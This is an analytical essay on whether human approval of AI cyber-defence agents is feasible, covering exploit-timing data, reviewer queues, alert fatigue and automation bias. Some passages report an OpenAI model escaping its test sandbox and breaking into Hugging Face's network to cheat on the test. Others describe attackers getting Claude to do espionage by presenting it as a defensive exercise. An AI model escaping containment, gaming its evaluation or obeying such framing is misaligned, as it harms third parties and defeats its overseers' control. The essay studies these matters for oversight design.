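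Even so, Johnson accepts that automation generally helps when the information is good and the judgment fairly predictable. This could include much of the routine work Hermann wants to hand over, so the two camps disagree less about everyday defence than their slogans suggest. Johnson was also writing in 2022, about command in general and about narrow systems, each built for one task. Language models can now use context described in words, such as the payroll run, which weakens the claim that machines are cut off from it. Like people, they still have to guess at an adversary's intentions.

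### Designing the team instead of adding a person

Lauren Kahn, a research analyst, supports human judgment but not compulsory approval. In her November 2025 essay for Perry World House, she argues that a human in the loop creates a "false sense of security", because putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk. It can even add to the load on people already under stress.

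Her main example is the launch of an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck. Under the Navy's manual, pilots should try to stay out of the loop while watching closely. They keep their hands off the stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely, but they are still responsible for the aircraft.

Kahn would therefore focus on testing systems together with their users, training those users and writing doctrine that accounts for automation bias. She thinks armed forces are well placed to do this because they control who uses a system and how those people train. She also points out that American policy calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment over military AI, which allows different degrees of control.

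The carrier example supports her claim that intervention can do harm, but it is an easy case for automation. Catapult launches resemble one another, engineers understand the physics, and no opponent feeds the flight computer false readings. An agent deciding whether to disconnect a server has none of these advantages.

Dotterrer and colleagues, at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, want people to take a more active part, as "mission orchestrators" of offensive agents. The person would direct the operation and decide what deserves attention, and the agents would supply speed, scale and technical execution. They favor this because the agents they reviewed lost track of long operations, overlooked important targets and performed inconsistently. One advanced model, GPT-5.2 Codex, completed none of the tasks in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations.

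An argument for keeping a human orchestrator because of the models' weaknesses may no longer hold as the models improve. The Cipher Brief cites Anthropic's descriptions of a later model, Mythos Preview, as able to find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human input. If agents become reliable at long operations, the argument will have to depend on Johnson's reasons instead, such as the danger of escalation.

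Dotterrer and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not know how often an orchestrator should check the agents' work. Agents work so fast that sorting the important findings from the noise is likely to overwhelm her. The right amount of independence for the agents probably changes from one phase of an operation to the next, and nobody yet knows where it should change.

They consider autonomous defence less ready than human-directed offence, because a defensive agent must work continuously on a changing network. The Army is nevertheless exploring autonomy in defence first. A general may reasonably prefer to take risks on his own network, where he has the authority to act and a mistake is less likely to start a conflict, but this does not make the defensive agents more capable.

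### When the person has nothing left to do

The second reply faces the critics' original objection that an organisation can keep a human approver who no longer exercises judgment. Johnson's article gives an example for each side. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air force officer, overrode an automated missile-attack warning triggered by sunlight reflecting off clouds. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy, its operators failed to correct the error, and a US pilot died. Both systems had people in a position to object, so their presence alone cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

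Johnson himself expects the line between machine prediction and human judgment to blur, as tired or hurried people defer to the software and commanders feel pressure to move first. He doubts that training and recruitment will relieve the pressure on junior officers. He shows why human judgment is valuable but not how to protect it.

Annett and Giordano argue that risk rises when people disengage, and not simply because a machine has more autonomy. They consider conditions most dangerous when oversight is passive and responsibility is unclear. They propose continuous interaction, in which operators interpret and shape the system's output instead of waiting for something to approve.

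An essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, questions the assumption behind all such proposals, that people and machines will do better together because each has decision-making abilities the other lacks. It raises the possibility that adding people to a machine-speed system could impair it. The inference is indeed weak. A team may have more abilities than either member and still perform worse, because its members have to pass work to each other and one of them is slow.

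### What Army Cyber Command does now

Army Cyber Command is trying to keep human judgment while preparing to delegate more to machines. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten soldiers and civilians who build AI agents, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026). By August the command had seventeen "agentic mission elements" searching the Pentagon's network every day, as well as agents that play the attacker in tests.

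It treats each agent much like a recruit. The agent gets a work role, such as host analyst or data engineer, and trains to the same standard as a person in that role. It then goes on a mission while a human watches, and is retrained if it makes a mistake, as Eubank explained in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). By October the command had mapped out agents for an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks.

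Every team of agents checks in daily with a human team that reviews its work, according to MeriTalk (2026). A governance board then decides which tasks an agent may perform unsupervised, as Ceder reported for Military Times. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes an AI Governance Board at the command, possibly the same body, that oversees compliance and deployment. Eubank said in August that no agent could accept risk on the command's behalf, and in October that all work still had a human in the loop. He wants to reduce the guardrails gradually.

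Eubank's own figures show that the checking could become hard. He said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, a daily check covers about three months of one officer's work. Reviewing that work may take far less time than doing it, but a daily check, unlike approval before each action, happens after the agent has acted. That may be enough for a report that someone will read before acting, but it is too late to stop the agent from disconnecting a server that morning.

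The board has to decide how good an agent's record must be. If an agent completes 300 supervised tasks without an error, the board can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below one in a hundred, provided that later tasks resemble those. An agent that then performs 1,000 tasks a day could still make nearly ten mistakes daily. Eubank says none of the agents has strayed so far, but he credits the tight framework around them, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do with more freedom. The command has described its procedures in speeches and interviews without giving error rates.

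Eubank put the remaining question to his own side: "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?"

### Time, attention and foreseeability

The two sides disagree on three questions of fact, the first being whether a person has time to decide. Supporters of delegation believe that many attacks do their damage before a person could reach a sound decision. Opponents can accept that this is true of some attacks but deny that it is typical. An agent might also take a small temporary step, such as blocking one connection, to give a person time to consider a larger one.

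Both sides claim that their approach protects human attention. Geer and Hermann expect people to judge better when software handles the routine cases. Annett and Giordano fear that people who mostly watch will disengage. An analyst who no longer handles ordinary cases may also get worse at recognising strange ones. Experiments on people are needed to test whether they decide better when they have fewer decisions to make.

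Foreseeability is the hardest of the three because both replies depend on it. An approver has to predict what one action will do under current conditions, while someone who writes limits for an agent has to predict what every permitted action might do under future conditions. The rule-writer has months instead of minutes and can consult colleagues, but she does not know that the payroll will be running or that the inventory will be out of date when the agent acts. Either reply could work if people can predict how the effects of actions spread through a network, but if they cannot, the rule-writer will be guessing just as the approver would.

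## How much time cyber decisions allow

A fifteen-minute decision is fast enough for some intervals in a cyber operation and too slow for others. These intervals include the time attackers take to exploit a newly published flaw, the time an intruder takes to spread after getting in, the time a security team takes to contain the intruder after noticing, and the time between an attack and a government's decision on how to respond. People who want machines to act without approval argue that attacks now move too fast for anyone to approve the response. The Cipher Brief's essay calls this "arithmetic", but its main figure covers only the first of these intervals.

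### From disclosure to exploitation

A coalition of security researchers runs the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how soon attackers exploit software flaws after disclosure. According to The Cipher Brief, the average time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. It is projected to reach an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028.

*The Signatories*, Zero Day Clock's methodology page, defines the average as the time from a flaw's publication in the US National Vulnerability Database to its first confirmed exploitation. The site leaves out about 98.5 per cent of the roughly 235,000 flaws published since 2018 because they have no confirmed exploitation. The average therefore measures how quickly attackers exploit the flaws they do use, and does not measure how likely they are to exploit any particular flaw.

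Exploitation in recent years also looks faster than it really is, as the site's operators acknowledge. If attackers exploit one flaw ten days before disclosure and another a hundred days after, the average is 45 days. Until the second attack happens, however, the site can count only the first, and the average is minus ten. Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide*, checked in May 2026, gives a mean of 830 days for 273 flaws from 2018 and 2.4 days for 44 flaws from 2026. By then, attackers had had about eight years to exploit the 2018 flaws after disclosure, but at most a few months for the 2026 flaws.

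The mean was still 2.4 days, although The Cipher Brief's essay from the same month says it had fallen below a day. By August it was minus 23 hours, according to Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, a post for a company that sells security testing. Gerlach argues that late attacks missing from the data can pull the average towards zero but never below it. The two-flaw example shows that this is wrong. The average can be negative only if some attacks came before publication, but whether it is negative can still depend on the missing ones.

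The early figures may err in the other direction. The US cybersecurity agency CISA began its list of exploited flaws only in November 2021, and the list gives the date CISA added each flaw, which can be long after the first attack. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, thinks the steep fall reflects the records more than attackers' behaviour. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial rival to the site's sources, and points out that the official publication date is often later than the real disclosure, so an attack that followed disclosure can appear to have come first. For 2024 the site counted 320 zero-days, flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of disclosure, while VulnDB had 89. The site also used to count demonstration code on GitHub as an exploit, but no longer does.

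Most of the Zero Day Clock's exploitation dates come from the security company VulnCheck, whose own analysis is much less alarming. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers the 495 flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, whatever their age. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. This median includes a flaw published in 2022 and first exploited in 2026 as a four-year gap, whereas the Zero Day Clock would assign that flaw to 2022. Garrity also found about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, in line with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. He had endorsed the Zero Day Clock's warning, so he had no obvious reason to play the problem down.

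Two other security companies use different start and end points. Rapid7 measures how long a flaw takes to reach CISA's list. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which covers intrusions investigated by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, compares when a flaw was first exploited with when its patch, the software update that fixes it, was released.

| Source | Starts at | Ends at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
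| Zero Day Clock | Publication, for flaws from one year | First confirmed exploitation | Mean 21 days for 2025, 2.4 for early 2026; median 0 for both |
| Garrity | Publication, for flaws of any age | First evidence of exploitation | Median 120 days in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Addition to CISA's list | Median down from 8.5 days to 5.0 |
| Kutscher | Release of a patch | Exploitation | Mean of about minus 7 days in 2025 |

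Attackers are probably getting faster, but these figures are weak evidence about human approval. If attackers exploit a flaw a week before a patch exists, an AI agent cannot install the patch in time either. When a patch does exist, most of the delay comes from steps other than approval. The median time to install one rose from 32 days to 43, according to the security company Tenable's summary of Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, and a fifteen-minute review is a tiny part of that. CrowdStrike says Chinese-linked groups exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of demonstration code becoming public. Even against them, a team would have time for the review but not for a six-week delay.

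Human review would become the longest step in patching if software could write, test and install a reliable patch in minutes, a concern raised in The Cipher Brief.

### From entry to spread

Once an intruder is inside, the analyst's deadline is closer to breakout time, the industry's term for the interval between first access and a move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout time for criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one case the intruders began copying data within four minutes. The company says attackers were 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. CrowdStrike bases these figures on its own tracking of attackers, and it sells products to stop them.

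In the earlier example, the analyst reaches a decision about the login server after 55 minutes, but the average intruder moves to another machine after 29. If AI gathers the evidence, she can decide within 16 minutes, leaving 13 to spare if the alert arrives as soon as the intruder gets in. Faster tools can therefore make a human decision possible when an intruder moves at the average speed, but not when he moves in 27 seconds.

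She also does not know at the start whether an intruder is fast or slow, and an average does not show how many are fast. If nine intruders in ten took two minutes and the tenth took four and a half hours, the average would still be about 29 minutes, and she would be too late nine times out of ten.

Some criminals break into networks and pass the access to a second group, which may then deploy ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, though another Mandiant summary says only that the hand-off "sometimes" takes less than 30 seconds. The second group may not have done anything yet when the hand-off occurs. It happens so quickly because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The attackers made their decisions beforehand, and defenders can do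 the same.

It is also unclear how much of this speed comes from AI. CrowdStrike attributes faster breakouts to AI, but its average covers all criminals, including those who did not use it. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most still came from human and systemic failures. According to ExecutiveGov, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands Air Forces Cyber, said in August 2026 that agents compress months or years of reconnaissance and exploit development into "minutes and seconds", but his reported remarks included no measurements. Those steps also happen before attackers enter a network, when the analyst usually has nothing to approve.

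### How much of an attack AI can run alone

Fast software helps an attacker less if it often gets stuck and has to wait for help. Dotterrer and colleagues still judge that agents fall short of what real operations require, but defenders can no longer count on those shortcomings to slow an attack.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign known as GTG-1002. State-linked attackers got Claude to take part by presenting the operation as an authorised defensive exercise. The Modern War Institute essay summarises the account given by Anthropic, which sells Claude. In that account, Claude did most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations, from reconnaissance to stealing credentials, and people stepped in at only a handful of decision points. Claude used freely available testing tools and made reasoning errors, according to Dotterrer and colleagues.

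The campaign Anthropic described gives some support to each side of the debate. Between decision points, the AI worked faster than any human team could, and a defender approving every countermeasure would have struggled to keep up. But the attackers still made some decisions themselves and accepted the delay. They automated less than the opponent in The Cipher Brief's argument, who hands the whole cycle to software.

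In a controlled evaluation about seven months after Anthropic's disclosure, a leading model chained flaws together across simulated company networks. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, then warned that such models were months away from fundamentally reshaping cyber operations. A simulation can leave out much of what slows a real attack, such as staff who notice strange behaviour, reset passwords and cut off access. It may also not penalise an agent for activity that defenders could easily detect.

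In July 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, where it faced a real company's defences. Lennart Maschmeyer, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, describes the attack in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. The model found an unknown flaw in the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing it, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face's network to cheat on the test. It took 17,600 actions within four days. An agent that can do this has no general difficulty with multi-stage operations, however older models performed in benchmarks. But the model also tried flaws indiscriminately, and Maschmeyer thinks that is why Hugging Face noticed the attack.

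### From detection to containment

Human approval matters most after detection, while the team decides whether to disconnect a machine. Mandiant's headline figures do not cover this interval. One of them, dwell time, is easily mistaken for it but measures how long an intruder stays in a network before being discovered. Kutscher gives a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, up from 11, and 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers.

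Criminals who have waited 14 days may do nearly all their damage in the hour when they start encrypting files. An alert that arrives in that hour leaves little time for review, so fifteen minutes can matter more then than earlier in the attack.

Hugging Face detected its intruders almost instantly with the help of its own AI agents. Maschmeyer does not say how long containment took, but he does describe a delay unrelated to human approval. When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse the intrusion, the models' safeguards against misuse blocked the work, and the company had to use Chinese models that anyone can download and run instead.

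Human approval can add a delay much longer than the review itself, because requests may have to wait their turn. Suppose requests arrive at random and one analyst handles them in order. Each takes her two minutes on average, so she can handle 30 an hour, but some take much longer than others. In the standard mathematical model of such a queue, which assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, the mean time from request to approval is 1/(30 − λ) hours, where λ is the number of requests per hour.

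| Requests per hour | Share of time she is busy | Mean time to approval | Requests that take over 29 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes | Under 1% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 23% |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 62% |
| 30 or more | No spare time | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

At 29 requests an hour she has only two spare minutes, so she takes a long time to catch up when several arrive together. Going from 27 requests to 29 adds about 7 per cent to her work and triples the time to approval. Most requests then take longer than CrowdStrike's average breakout time, even though she still needs only two minutes for each. An attacker who can set off three false requests an hour could push her from 27 to 30, and the backlog would then keep growing.

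By the same formula, adding a second analyst to the same queue would cut the mean time at 29 requests an hour from an hour to about 2.6 minutes. With only one analyst, if three of the 29 requests are urgent and the analyst interrupts other work to handle them, those three take a little over two minutes on average while the rest wait.

The number of requests that reach our analyst depends mostly on the software that filters them first. CrowdStrike's threat hunters start from more than 14 million possible signs of attack a day and send customers about 36,000 alerts a year, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds*. That is about four alerts an hour across all customers. Our analyst could approve a response to each one a little over two minutes after it arrived, on average. If each review took ten minutes instead, which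 is more realistic for a likely intrusion, the average would be about half an hour, including time in the queue. Filtering makes the queue manageable, but if the filter discards a real attack, nobody reviews it.

What she approves also matters. The OpenAI model averaged about 183 actions an hour, six times what she could review. But she may stop all of them with one decision if she disconnects the machine the model is working from.

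The formula assumes that she judges as well with thirty people waiting as with none. Overload may make that untrue.

### From attack to political response

Speed matters much less when a government decides how to answer an attack. Lohn examines a proposition from the scholars Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog that cyber conflict moves at network speed tactically but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. An agent can move between machines in seconds, but a government needs far longer to work out who sent it, what they wanted and whether to retaliate.

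Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. An automatic counter-attack before then would have hit whatever machines the agents had used, and anyone who assumed a hostile state was behind them would have been wrong. The extra four days of investigation did not prolong the intruder's access, because a victim can cut off an intruder without identifying it.

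Maschmeyer thinks speed has drawbacks for attackers too. In his account, increasing a cyber operation's speed, intensity or control tends to reduce the others. An AI agent may use crude methods that are easy to detect, attack the wrong company or invent the data it was supposed to steal. People can prevent some of these errors, but their involvement slows the operation. He argues that creativity and deception matter more as the stakes rise, so states gain least from fully automating their most ambitious operations.

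This argument depends partly on AI remaining bad at some things. The OpenAI model had already found a previously unknown flaw and escaped a supposedly secure environment, so it had some creativity. Maschmeyer himself expects attackers to have an advantage for a time while slower organisations adopt AI defences. Improvements in AI would do less to weaken his argument about control, since a state that wants a specific effect on a specific network will still have reason to check before acting.

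Offensive planners have more time than defenders because they choose when to start. Gaining access to a target can take long enough for lawyers and commanders to review the operation while operators prepare it, so approval need not cause a delay. Once the operation begins, defenders may respond within seconds, and operators cannot seek new approval each time. Whoever approves the plan therefore has to consider those responses beforehand.

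Defenders can prepare in a similar way. Before any intrusion, a company can identify the dates when its login server must stay connected and plan how to keep the most important services running without it at other times. The analyst then only has to establish whether an intrusion is happening and whether anything has changed since the plan was made. Some organisations go further and write pre-authorised limits.

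### Which decisions leave no time

There is no time for human judgment when the damage will be done before a person can decide, even with the evidence ready and no other decisions waiting. Examples are isolating a laptop when an intruder can spread from it in seconds, and blocking a connection when a data theft already under way will finish in a minute or two.

The login server is a harder case. An intruder may reach another machine within a minute, but disconnecting the server would also cut off forty services. The agent could disable the stolen account at once and leave the decision about the server to the analyst. That gives her fifteen minutes to decide if the intruder has only that account. If he has five others that the agent doesn't know about, he can keep moving between machines while she decides.

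Most decisions about patching and long-running espionage leave time for human approval. Testing and installing a patch take much longer than approving it. A team that finds a spy after 122 days can usually take an hour to decide whether to expel or watch the intruder, unless the intruder has begun to destroy data. Decisions about retaliation allow even more time.

Sometimes analysts have too little time because the organisation has hired too few of them. An analyst who receives 29 requests an hour and works alone may respond too late to nearly two-thirds of them.

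## What overload does to the people who review

A heavy load can make people worse reviewers as well as slower ones. They lose track of facts they need, overlook things on their own screens, stop reading some kinds of alert and accept what the machine proposes. More of the research behind these claims involved pilots, nurses or laboratory volunteers than security staff.

### Memory and attention

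To decide about the login server, the analyst has to keep several facts in mind at once: which account the intruder stole, which machines he has reached, which services need the server, and that payroll runs tonight. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) summarises research that puts the limit of working memory at about four such items when people cannot rehearse them. Going over that limit makes thinking break down, not just slow down. If a second account starts behaving oddly, the analyst may forget about payroll and still decide quickly and confidently.

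Moderate stress can improve performance, but severe stress narrows attention to the immediate task, an effect psychologists call attentional tunnelling. An analyst focused on a login server may not see a warning about a database on the same screen, and she won't know she missed it. Slow attacks are especially easy to miss because they may produce only a few medium-severity alerts in different parts of the network, and these alerts mean little until someone connects them.

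Conklin and colleagues apply these findings to a hypothetical submarine technician who monitors the security of nearly a thousand network nodes while tracking nearby vessels and planning the use of weapons. His display lists hidden malware beside outdated printer firmware, and some warnings never clear because the system was delivered with the fault. He is busiest when the submarine passes through crowded waters at shallow depth, which is also when an intrusion would do the most harm. They present the link between these conditions and worse review as a hypothesis for others to test.

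Security teams face a similar problem, because an attack itself produces alerts. A team that copes with its alerts on an average day may have too many to read during an attack.

### Learning to ignore alerts

Alert fatigue develops more slowly, through experience. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and then interviewed 21 staff from seven security operations centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. One lead analyst said that 99 per cent of alerts were false positives, "but we still have to look at them".

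The interviews showed that most of these alarms were what staff called benign triggers, in which the software had correctly detected what it was set up to detect, but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The security team could not switch the alarm off, because a real attack on the same company would look much the same.

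Ignoring such alarms can be reasonable. If 99 in every 100 alerts of one kind are harmless and each takes five minutes to check, an analyst spends more than eight hours finding one attack. But if she learns to dismiss the whole category, she may miss an intruder whose activity triggers the same kind of alert.

Something like this may have happened at the American retailer Target in 2013. Its new detection software found the attackers' malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's security staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm, and say most centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust the tools. False alarms can therefore weaken human review and also discourage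 the automation that might replace it.

Commercial pressure adds to the number of alerts. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks told the researchers that they reported almost anything suspicious to customers, partly to avoid looking incompetent or incurring fines. This gives customers more to read.

The evidence that false alarms change behaviour is stronger for hospitals than for security operations centres. Conklin and colleagues cite studies in which 85 to 99.4 per cent of clinical alarms were invalid, and others which found that staff responded more slowly to real ones. Alahmadi's team recorded what security staff said about their work but did not measure how many attacks tired analysts missed. They recruited participants through senior managers and claimed no statistical significance for the survey. An earlier study found that staff in security operations centres did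 not consider false positives a major problem. Some of the disagreement may come from the term "false positive", since an analyst can be tired of alarms set off by legitimate activity and still think the detector works.

### How many alerts a team receives

The most cited figure is 4,484 alerts per team per day. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to "a global study". The figure comes from a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software. Teams in that survey said they could not deal with 67 per cent of their alerts. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports on a later Vectra survey, in which hundreds of professionals complained about false alarms from their suppliers' tools. Both surveys rely on what staff reported to a company that had a product to sell them.

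People could not review 4,484 alerts a day by hand. At five minutes each, that would take about 374 hours, or 47 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Even the third that teams said they could deal with would take 123 hours a day and occupy 15 people. Either most alerts get much less than five minutes, or software and selective reading remove them first.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted 115 million network alerts in four years of one centre's logs, or about 79,000 a day. This is a better measurement than Vectra's because it comes from logs rather than from asking staff. However, no team could read that many alerts, so the count is a worse guide to anyone's workload.

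Alert counts depend heavily on where in the process they are taken. In the terms Alahmadi's team used, security tools produce alerts, and central software combines several alerts into one alarm for an analyst. In their survey, 45 per cent of respondents reported fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some at large enterprises reported more than 100,000 with fewer than 20 analysts. To estimate overload, an organisation would need to count the decisions that reach each person and measure how long each takes to make properly.

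### What a partly read queue lets through

An invented example shows how much unread proposals matter. Suppose an agent makes ten harmful proposals among many sound ones. The analyst has time to read a third of all the proposals properly and approves the rest unread. She recognises nine in ten of the harmful ones she reads, so she stops three of the ten (10 × ⅓ × 0.9) and seven go ahead.

| What changes | Harmful proposals she reads | Share she recognises | Harmful proposals she stops |
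|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3 | 90% | 3 |
| She becomes a perfect judge | 3.3 | 100% | 3.3 |
| She gets time to read twice as many | 6.7 | 90% | 6 |
| She reads twice as many in the same time, and recognises half as many | 6.7 | 45% | 3 |
| Better ranking puts eight of the ten in the third she reads | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |

Improving the reviewer's judgment helps almost nothing here, because she never judges most of the harmful proposals. Telling her to read faster may not help either. Choosing well which proposals she reads helps most, but software often makes that choice. If the agent that made the proposals also ranks them by risk, it may rank its worst mistakes lowest because it did not detect them.

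She could refuse whatever she hasn't read, but that would block the sound proposals along with the harmful ones.

### Trusting the machine too much

Accepting the machine's answer is the quickest way to shorten a queue. Researchers divide the errors of automation bias into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when the analyst disconnects a healthy server because the agent flagged it as infected. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. An approval step gives her a chance to avoid errors of commission, but it cannot prompt her to catch an omission, because the agent sends no request about an intruder it has not detected.

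In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on how people monitor automation, many of them with pilots or with volunteers doing simulated flight tasks. As Conklin and colleagues summarise this line of research, people check reliable automation less when other tasks compete for their attention, and the problem is worse when the automation's reliability stays constant. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), similarly concluded that people made significantly more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

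*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment set in a national security context, in which 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries judged whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more aircraft, with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation appeared to come from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

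People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a little knowledge making people overconfident.

Changing an answer is not necessarily an error, though. On average, participants had identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had good reason to want help. The experiment shows who takes an AI's advice more clearly than who takes too much of it. Participants also had no queue, competing task or shift to get through, so the experiment provides little evidence about overload beyond the effect of a short deadline.

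Hurried approval can have causes other than bias in the reviewer. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds to decide on a strike are probably wrong. They say Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, training individual officers to be more sceptical would have changed little.

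### Losing practice

In her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, which tend to be harder. Operators are also expected to take over when the machine fails, but they have had little recent practice and may not know how the system reached its current state. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where an operator might watch a stable process for weeks before having to control it by hand.

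Similarly, a network defence analyst who investigates twenty unusual logins a day learns what a typical one looks like. If an agent closes nineteen of them, she sees only the strangest one and has less to compare it with. If the agent then fails and she has to take over, she will not have spent the morning working in the logs.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes how researchers introduced an AI assistant into a working security operations centre. Two of them worked there and first used the assistant themselves. They then offered it for four months to analysts whom managers considered experienced. The assistant gathered evidence from several systems and drafted reports, and the analyst decided. Such analysts know what the evidence should look like because they used to collect it. Someone who starts the job with the assistant may never learn this, but that is an inference from Bainbridge's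 argument, and nobody has measured it in this deployment.

### Why the cures conflict

People can also fail by ignoring a machine's correct output. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

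Raising fewer false alarms can keep people from ignoring a system, but people also stop checking a system that is nearly always right. In her essay for Perry World House, Kahn makes the related point that tools which reduce mental effort encourage people to hand over judgment they should keep.

Measures meant to stop reviewers trusting AI too much can add to their workload or backfire. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for software flaws, also summarises research on human users. Making people decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, but it takes longer, so an analyst with a full queue falls further behind and has more reason to skip alerts. Explanations can increase over-reliance unless they make the answer much easier to check than to work out. Warning people about the machine's mistakes could make them reject its good advice along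 with the bad.

A more reliable agent can be safer even if it makes the analyst less alert. Suppose one agent makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 proposals, and its errors keep the analyst alert enough to catch 80 per cent of them, so 40 go ahead. A better agent makes ten mistakes in 1,000, and she trusts it so much that she catches only 20 per cent, so eight go ahead. The better agent causes less damage, even though she stops only two of its mistakes, compared with 160 of the first agent's.

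These invented figures show how approval can become nominal while operations become safer. The arrangement remains safer only while the agent stays reliable. If an attacker makes the better agent err as often as the worse one, and the analyst still catches 20 per cent of mistakes, 160 mistakes in 1,000 will go ahead.

### Whether AI lightens the load

The best evidence that AI can help analysts comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) compared analysts who reviewed reported phishing emails with and without one of the company's AI agents. Those with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work, and their verdicts were 77 per cent more accurate. They also spent 53 per cent more time on malicious emails. The agent's ranking of the queue and its explanations both contributed to the gain in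 efficiency.

Bono also reports that analysts did not simply accept the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious. That is good evidence against one form of automation bias, though it comes from the company that sells the agent. Accepting a "harmless" verdict on an attack email is the more dangerous mistake for a security team, and an agent that moves emails it judges harmless down the queue makes that mistake easier. Judging an email is also a narrower task than deciding whether to disconnect the login server.

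Other favourable evidence is weaker. Mohsin and colleagues report that an assistant they built reduced analysts' work, but they tested it in a simulated network. Conklin and colleagues cite a long-running study in a live centre, where analysts mostly used language models to make sense of evidence and seldom to reach a final verdict. If that pattern is common, analysts may still do much of the judging themselves. A wider literature survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), concludes that the evidence does not yet support leaving security-critical decisions entirely to AI.

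Staff themselves give mixed reports. ISC2, a professional association that certifies security workers, surveyed 856 of them who use AI in their jobs. Sivesind (2026), in *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*, gives the main results:

- 63 per cent said they spent more time reviewing and validating AI output.
- 65 per cent said they spent more time deciding when to trust or act on its recommendations.
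- 48 per cent said AI had lowered their stress, and 32 per cent said it had raised it.
- 89 per cent said AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes at their organisations.

These answers describe how people feel about their work and do not measure time or accuracy. The 89 per cent is the share of respondents whose organisation had experienced such outcomes, not the share of recommendations that were wrong. Respondents under more stress were more likely to spend their time on validation, but this does not show that validation caused the stress. Half said their organisation held the human decision-maker accountable for an AI's mistake, which would give that person a reason to check carefully.

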